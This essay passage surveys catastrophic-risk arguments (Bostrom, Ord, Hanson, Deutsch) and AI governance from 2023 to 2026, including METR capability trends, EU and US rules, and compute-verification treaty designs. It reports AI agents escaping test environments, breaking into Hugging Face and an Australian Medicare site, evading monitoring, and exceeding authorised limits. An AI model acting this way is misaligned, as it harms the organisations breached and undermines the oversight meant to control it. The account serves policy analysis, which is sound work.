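- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
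- **Limited global governance.** The world has no dependable way to solve problems that require cooperation when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. His claim is therefore easier to satisfy than one about extinction.

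| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easily made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from causing it | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight harm | Global warming several times as severe |
| 0 | A technology that seems safe has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

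The danger from individuals and small groups depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device with a year's work, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

By the mid-1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could hope to disarm the other. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, fear might have driven either government to attack first, even if its leaders were sane.

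The hidden kind of risk also has precedents. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Before the American test at Bikini in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

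### The case for surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four ways out of the danger. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would be a permanent loss. Changing people's motives would reduce the risk only modestly. Suppose a new weapon would ruin civilization if enough people were willing to use it, and the number needed might be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If 10,000 such people exist, disaster is certain. Halving their number lowers the probability only to log₁₀(5,000) ÷ 4, or about 92%. Bostrom himself guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause such destruction, the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk by 5 or 10%.

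That leaves policing and global governance. To stop individuals, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to interrupt an attack in preparation. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Such policing would do little to prevent a first strike by a government. That would require an authority able to restrain every state. A pathogen that could kill billions after a single release would require both policing and global governance, because one country that refused to police its laboratories would endanger all the others.

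Bostrom doubts that governments can wait until they see the danger. A blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result the week after it is published, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He suggests that states could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he accepts that this would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and that he is leaving their drawbacks largely aside. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about the hypothesis, complains that critics often overlook these qualifications.

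### Ord's virtues and his estimates

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, stated a similar view in the title of a conversation published by Edge, *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*. In *The Precipice* (2020), he examined humanity's character as if humanity were one person. He called traits such as patience, prudence and wisdom "civilisational virtues", and compared humanity today to an adolescent, strong enough to do lasting harm but inclined to neglect the future. As one example, he noted that the Biological Weapons Convention's yearly budget of $1.4 million was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

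Comparing humanity to an adolescent describes neglect vividly, but it explains less than Tegmark's account of incentives. Humanity cannot resolve to be careful as a reckless teenager can, because states and companies decide separately and nobody can decide for all of them.

Ord also estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He used the term to mean extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential.

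| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| All natural causes except pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI with aims that conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 |
| All causes, including others not listed | 1 in 6 |

Ord's estimate of one in six over a century is about 0.18% a year. His estimates were personal judgements that already allowed for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the risks. His figure for natural risks has the best support because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had been as high as 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. We have no comparable record for engineered pandemics or AI, which account for most of his total.

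Other informed people gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 1%. Ord's estimate covers more outcomes than extinction and a longer period, but that probably explains only part of the difference. In 2024 he wrote that the risk from climate change now looked lower and the risk from nuclear war higher.

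### Would slower science be safer?

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who builds on Popper's work, thinks slowing the growth of knowledge is the greater danger. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which criticises Rees's pessimism, he argued that with the right knowledge people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow. Nobody can predict what research will discover, so nobody can know which research to stop, and stopping it may prevent a cure. Deutsch also expected open societies to stay ahead of their enemies, because people who suppress criticism make discoveries slowly.

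The ozone layer supports Deutsch's argument. Companies had been selling CFCs for more than forty years before two chemists worked out that the gases threatened it, and holding back atmospheric chemistry would have delayed that discovery further. Covid-19 vaccines support his argument too. But it shows only that people can find solutions, not that they will find them in time. An enemy can also copy discoveries it could not have made itself. The Soviet Union suppressed criticism, yet spies helped it build an atomic bomb.

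### Is the danger really growing?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else, though many people in the technology industry said they could. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one living 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how many people different weapons could kill. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon scored about the same per dollar, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

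Later events do not clearly refute Kelly. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner, killing 149 other people. But in 2003 a man with a carton of flammable liquid set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. The cost of some dangerous ingredients, however, such as made-to-order DNA, has clearly fallen. Hanson is therefore right about the harm so far, but those who worry about the future have better evidence about the means of causing harm.

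Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that a black ball would be a sudden break, so past trends would give no warning. This answer is logically sound, but it means that no quiet period could count against the hypothesis. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might invent. He still thinks evidence can make it more or less plausible. Before scientists understood nuclear physics, it would have seemed absurd that bringing two inert lumps of metal together could destroy a city. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer in 1945, predicted that the bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives".

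Hanson also objected to looking for new benefits of strong governance without looking equally hard for new costs. He feared that unlikely but extreme scenarios would distort policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he cited policymakers' poor response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he took a similar view of AI, saying that it was probably too early for much of the effort to reduce its risks. Bostrom and Hanson disagree here about how much warning a danger would give, which matters because waiting saves effort if there are years of warning but may be fatal if there are only days.

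### The danger of concentrated power

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group of thinkers was defining the risks to humanity and proposing remedies for everyone. They warned that drastic measures such as mass surveillance could create new dangers, and wanted ordinary citizens to have far more say in which risks a society takes.

Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad one might never allow anyone to try an alternative. As a safeguard, he proposes dividing control of the surveillance system so that it reveals information only when several independent parties consent. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

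The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence for Cremer and Kemp's argument. Few states have watched their citizens more closely, yet that surveillance did not stop the government from producing anthrax, and the secret police helped to hide the Sverdlovsk accident. Bostrom acknowledges that stronger control at home might make conflict between states worse. A world authority could in theory prevent that, but he says a single superpower strong enough to impose order on the rest would also meet his argument's requirements. Other governments would have strong reasons to resist such a power, possibly by force.

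Repression might also produce more people who want to destroy everything, the "apocalyptic residual". *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (Ćirković) suggests that totalitarian rule and ideology radicalise a significant part of this group. Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. The idea is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how common the effect is.

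### An ambiguous hypothesis

Ćirković also finds the phrase "technological development continues" ambiguous. People choose what to research, but Bostrom's urn makes invention look random, as if governments could only react to whatever comes out. If people could direct research, technological development would continue without the disorder the hypothesis assumes.

The phrase "at some point" is also a problem because it sets no time limit. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding a devastating nuclear war would fall just below 5% after 3,000 years. Existing weapons would therefore make the hypothesis true, unless it is read strictly to mean that devastation must soon follow the discovery, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim suggests that growing complexity could also bring civilization down without any single disastrous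 invention.

Ćirković wants researchers to look into the urn by mapping possible technologies in advance and marking the dangerous branches. He answers the objection that this is too complicated by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, including Orville Wright, who said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris.

Those examples also weaken his case, because the map would depend on the same kinds of expert. A map drawn up in early 1933 with Rutherford's advice would have left out the atomic bomb. An accurate map would raise Szilard's difficulty again, since it would show attackers where to look. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on the misuse of AI, raises a related question about systems that refuse dangerous requests. Someone has to decide which truths are too dangerous to reveal, and it is not obvious who should.

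### Can societies supply safety without mass surveillance?

Nielsen suspects that there are alternatives to Bostrom's panopticon, but says he does not yet know which is most promising. He treats safety as something a society supplies, and argues in his 2024 essay that markets supply it well when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. For example, after several early crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, rival manufacturers learned to build safer planes. Markets supply safety badly when the harm is slow, is hard to see or falls on other people, as it did with CFCs.

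One remedy from economics is to tax a product by the expected harm it does to others. The tax on a product with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion of damage would be $1 million. Nielsen is interested in applying this to AI but recognizes that the harm would be hard to price. Recent American administrations' estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide have ranged from under $10 to over $200, even though scientists can measure the emissions. The two sides in the dispute over H5N1 experiments disagreed about the risk by many orders of magnitude, so taxes based on their estimates would have differed just as much.

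Nielsen also asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect freedom as well as prevent catastrophe. He calls such a system "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning it would come with very strong guarantees, though not a mathematical proof. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done much less harm. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so he thinks there is plenty of room to improve them. He has not offered a design, and companies' restraint so far is weak evidence about what a government would do with the same information in an emergency.

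### Protective technologies first

A middle course is to change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because a vaccine is more useful if it arrives before the weapon it protects against. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a similar programme called d/acc. Nielsen points out that neither man has explained how to make protective technologies profitable, since markets supply too little of a protection that benefits everyone.

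Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 20 years and a defence against it in 30, with a 2% chance of disaster each year in between.

| | Years without a defence | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 10 | 18% |
| One country brings the defence forward by five years | 5 | 10% |
| Everyone also delays the danger by five years | 0 | None from this gap |

A single government or foundation could speed up protective technology by spending money. Slowing dangerous technology requires everyone who could develop it to hold back. If 20 laboratories could develop it and each had an independent 95% chance of refraining, the chance that all would refrain would be only 36%. Differential development therefore avoids some of the coordination that a ban would need, but slowing dangerous technology still requires it.

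Restraint has proved difficult even in seemingly easy cases. One of Bostrom's plainest recommendations is that nobody should work on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make a secret plant smaller and harder to find. American regulators had already licensed a company to build a commercial plant of this kind in 2012. The company never built it, but work on the technology has continued.

It is also hard to tell which technologies are protective. Sagan's asteroid rocket could be used as a weapon, and the scientists who altered H5N1 said they were helping to prepare vaccines. In 1972 the superpowers limited even missile defences because they thought them dangerous. Bostrom also admits that a good defence against some weapons may never exist, so a better order of invention would only delay the danger.

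Some protections work for whoever adopts them. A country can filter the air in its hospitals or stockpile vaccines on its own. Other protections depend on nearly everyone taking part. A supplier that checks its DNA orders does little good if a customer it turns away can buy the same sequence from a supplier that doesn't.

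## 2023–2026: how fast governments and companies have responded to advanced AI

AI now has a data series of the kind Robin Hanson found missing, though it measures what AI systems can do rather than the harm they cause. The series allows a rough comparison between the pace of AI progress and the dates of the rules for it.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting an S-shaped curve, which can be written as:

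Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
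| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and by Britain's AI Security Institute are close to four months. The rise in the table from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months is a doubling about every four and a half months.

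METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models passed that point in spring 2026, so this series can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed.

### Two years in European law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could fine the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, only from August 2026. How much the models improved in those 24 months depends heavily on the doubling time.

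| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 89 days | 8.2 | Nearly 300-fold |

The last few months of this period lie beyond what METR can measure well, so these figures partly assume that the trend continued.

A legal duty to assess and reduce a model's risks applies to strong and weak models alike, so governance does not fall 64 times further behind when the technology grows 64-fold. Technical details in the law become outdated sooner. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that negotiators chose in 2023. The European Commission can change that number without a new law, much as members of the ozone treaty can speed up agreed cuts without ratifying them again.

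### Why longer tasks do not mean equal growth in danger

METR's tasks are mostly well-defined problems with a clear test of success. An attacker also needs access, materials and a poorly defended target, and AI that can complete longer tasks may help defenders too. While testing its own security in autumn 2026, OpenAI used AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) to find a flaw in a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The tool's developers have since released a fix.

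Nuclear weapons show that a technology's capability can grow faster than the danger it poses. The yield of the largest bombs rose about a thousandfold between August 1945 and March 1954, doubling roughly every ten months. The danger to a single city rose less, because the first bombs could already destroy most of one. Yields later stopped rising because armed forces had little use for anything bigger.

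The horizon can also understate danger, because it is set at a 50% chance of success and an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 1% chance and the attempts were independent, 200 of them would give an 87% chance of at least one success. Danger may also change little over several doublings of the horizon, then jump when a model first becomes able to finish some harmful task.

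### How quickly people noticed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered its main systems on 11 July and Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

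The second incident began earlier but took much longer to become known. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Someone noticed | By 13 July (2 days) | By 12 August (55 days) |
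| OpenAI's part became known to the victim | By 21 July (10 days) | 10 September (84 days) |

OpenAI took 55 days to find the Medicare breach, then waited another 29 before emailing the Australian agency. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government then took nine more days to inform the prime minister's office, which brought the total to 93 days.

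Hugging Face had staff and software monitoring for intruders. In Australia, neither the agency nor the company noticed anything at the time, and OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of old agent runs. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Victims that do not notice an intrusion depend on the developer to look for it and report it.

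The response to the Hugging Face attack also looks slower when measured from the first warning signs. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but staff decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a team had seen similar behaviour about a month before the alert. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some of these signs could have led it to act sooner. That was more candid than the American memorandum on the false missile alarm of 1979, which stressed that the system had worked properly.

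Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. It discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack became public, so another company's disclosure may have prompted it to search its records. Airlines can learn from pilots' reports to NASA in a similar way, but without waiting for a public scandal.

### Pauses and a dropped promise

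On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was moving resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that month that the company had also shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks.

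These pauses were too short to slow the technology much. If horizons double every four months, 11 days is less than a tenth of one doubling. The pauses were meant to repair security, and the September pause helped with that. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

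Outsiders have checked only part of this work. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports they had not verified the fixes.

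A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to the news site Semafor, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But every competitor can make the same argument, so a promise with that exception gives little protection when competition is closest.

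### Binding laws in Europe and the American states

The European AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers so far over frontier AI companies. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after these powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

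The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Sending formal questions within three months is quick compared with the UN Security Council's response to North Korea, which was caught in a false declaration in 1992 but not sanctioned until 2006. It is still unknown whether the Commission will impose a penalty.

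Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, were due in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The sixteen-month delay for high-risk uses allows time for four more doublings at the four-month rate. The same amendment added a ban, which applied from 2 December 2026, on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Breaking it can cost a company 7% of its turnover (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

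In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both deadlines are much shorter than the 29 days OpenAI waited before writing to Australia. However, California's definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics website might not count. Even if it did, the report would go to California's officials, not to the victim. Australia's government plans its own AI safety law for 2027.

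China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, earlier than Europe. Its rules deal mainly with content, data and user protection, and less with the risk that developers could lose control of a model.

### The White House accord

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that President Trump's administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety accord. It is voluntary (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and covers internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards.

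US officials and the companies that signed the AI accord agreed on a timetable for it on 3 December 2026. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

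Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the audit arrangements and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, so it would gain from stricter rules. She still has a point, because an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to offend it, as Boeing's in-house certifiers did. The accord would be more convincing if auditors had to publish their findings or if the government could reject a weak auditor.

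### Talks between governments

At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They announced this in separate texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts use different names for the technology because Trump prefers "super intelligence". The agreement came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, whereas Washington and Moscow took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline. But such agreements can end up never being carried out, as happened with the US-Russian plan of 2000 for a joint warning centre.

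When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions it. The agreement may have some value as a signal to both armed forces, but without a text it is unclear which decisions it covers. Neither country can check the other's software, either.

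The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where an international panel of scientists presented a preliminary report on AI's risks and benefits (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). Unlike the ozone treaty's panels, this one has no binding limits to inform. China has meanwhile founded a rival body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A second forum gives governments another place to talk, but it may also let each of them choose the one with the weaker requirements.

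The UN was discussing AI well before 2023. In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, warned about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and diplomats began discussing them in Geneva the following year. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Goldberg that the UN had arguably been ahead of many other organisations. She also recalled that during later negotiations on digital cooperation, developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology. Similar suspicions had divided negotiators on biological weapons. Dwan sees more agreement on AI safety now.

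In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments agreed to spend two years working out an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. They have not agreed whether it will be legally binding, and experts will make a recommendation on that as part of the work, according to Anews. In October, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026.

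On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, which is three doublings at the four-month rate. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to act, including that of the United States, whose president has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

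| Measure | Binding? | Checked by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, the Commission can evaluate models |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Partly, mainly through companies' own reports |
| Company pauses and safety policies | No | Partly, by evaluators the companies admit |
| White House accord | No | Not yet; companies are to hire auditors |
| US–China talks and incident channel | No | No |
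| UN scientific panel and Geneva dialogue | No | No |
| Shanghai organisation | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons process | Undecided | No |
| Guterres's framework | Only a proposal | Proposed |

### Is this fast or slow?

The length of the governance lag for AI depends on which warning it is measured from. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of scientists in a public statement that AI might cause human extinction, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for regulation. May 2023 is a reasonable starting point for frontier AI because the warning came from the people building the systems and reached lawmakers directly. Measuring from Nick Bostrom's book-length warning in 2014 would add nine years to the lag.

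| Danger | Governance lag | Whom the rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 26 years | The treaty's first members |
| Biological weapons | About 30 years | The treaty's first members, without inspections |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 15 years | The treaty's first members, later every country |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 9 years | Treaty members, but not France or China |
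| Gene splicing | About 2 years | American institutions with federal research money |
| Mirror bacteria | 19 months | American research with federal money |
| Frontier AI in the EU | 26 months to the first duties, 38 to fines | Companies that offer models in the EU |
| Frontier AI in American federal law | Over three and a half years so far | Nobody yet |
| Autonomous weapons | 13 years so far | Nobody yet |

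On these figures, the European response was fast. The first duties applied in August 2025, well before the incidents of 2026 and before any known catastrophe. The ozone treaty, by comparison, came after the ozone hole had opened. The European law also applies to American and Chinese companies that want European customers. The 2026 incidents, which caused no known deaths, led to disclosures, repairs and official inquiries within weeks or months.

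But passing a law within one government or bloc is easier than agreeing a treaty among rivals, so it is fairer to compare Europe's 26 months with the time other domestic rules took. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years after the first warning, and its gene-splicing rules took about two years. Europe's time is good by that standard, though not unusual. There is still no international limit on frontier AI. How quickly governments set up a forum is also a poor predictor of what it will achieve. The UN created its Atomic Energy Commission less than six months after Hiroshima, but the commission produced no agreement.

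If AI's dangers grow anywhere near as fast as its capabilities, the comparison with earlier lags also makes the response to AI look better than it is. A delay that would have mattered little for refrigerants could then matter a good deal for AI.

A larger weakness is the limited scope of the binding rules. The European law mainly covers models that companies put on the market and contains exemptions for research, while both OpenAI incidents began inside the company. OpenAI says the more capable of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If it opens proceedings, it will have to decide how far the law applies to such research.

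## 2023–2026: the dispute over nuclear and biological models for AI

International inspectors work inside plants that handle dangerous nuclear material, but none has a right to look inside an AI company. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI, an idea now known as an "IAEA for AI". Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, though most of these also stress how poorly it fits.

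In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) defends the idea. He points out that no international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that countries have no shared system for reporting AI incidents. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should go without that assurance.

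### What the inspectors would do

Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium. Most designs for AI would track compute, meaning the chips and processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer one of the most developed versions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, and their draft treaty would halt progress towards AI that is far more capable than people at every mental task. It would work roughly like this:

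1. Governments locate and declare the AI chips on their territory, and inspectors track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep them in a monitored data centre.
2. Developers may carry out training runs of up to 10²² calculations freely. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and the treaty forbids anything larger.
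3. Inspectors with physical access to the chips check whether they are training new models or only running existing ones.
4. Intelligence agencies and police search for hidden chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, tips from employees and inspections of suspicious sites.
5. Missing chips, a secret data centre or an unapproved training run would raise the alarm.
6. A council led by the United States and China oversees the response. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the project by other means.

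These limits are severe. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded that limit about fourfold. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one of that size.

The 16-chip limit follows from the other two numbers. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A run of 10²⁶ would need nearly 12,000 chips for 100 days, which would be much harder to hide.

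Inspectors could also enforce milder rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American think tank RAND, give the example of requiring developers to test, before releasing a model widely, whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers and hardware built not to exceed a set limit. An expert panel would revise the limit as training methods improved.

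Enforcement against the strongest countries is the weakest part of the draft treaty. The United States and China would judge their own compliance, and if one of them cheated, the other could retaliate or leave but could not overrule it. Baruch faced the same problem in 1946 when he tried to abolish the veto.

### How ready is the technology?

Inspectors would have to confirm that developers use declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this.

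| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of what they run | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare activity with the declared work and repeat part of it | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
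| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| Intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

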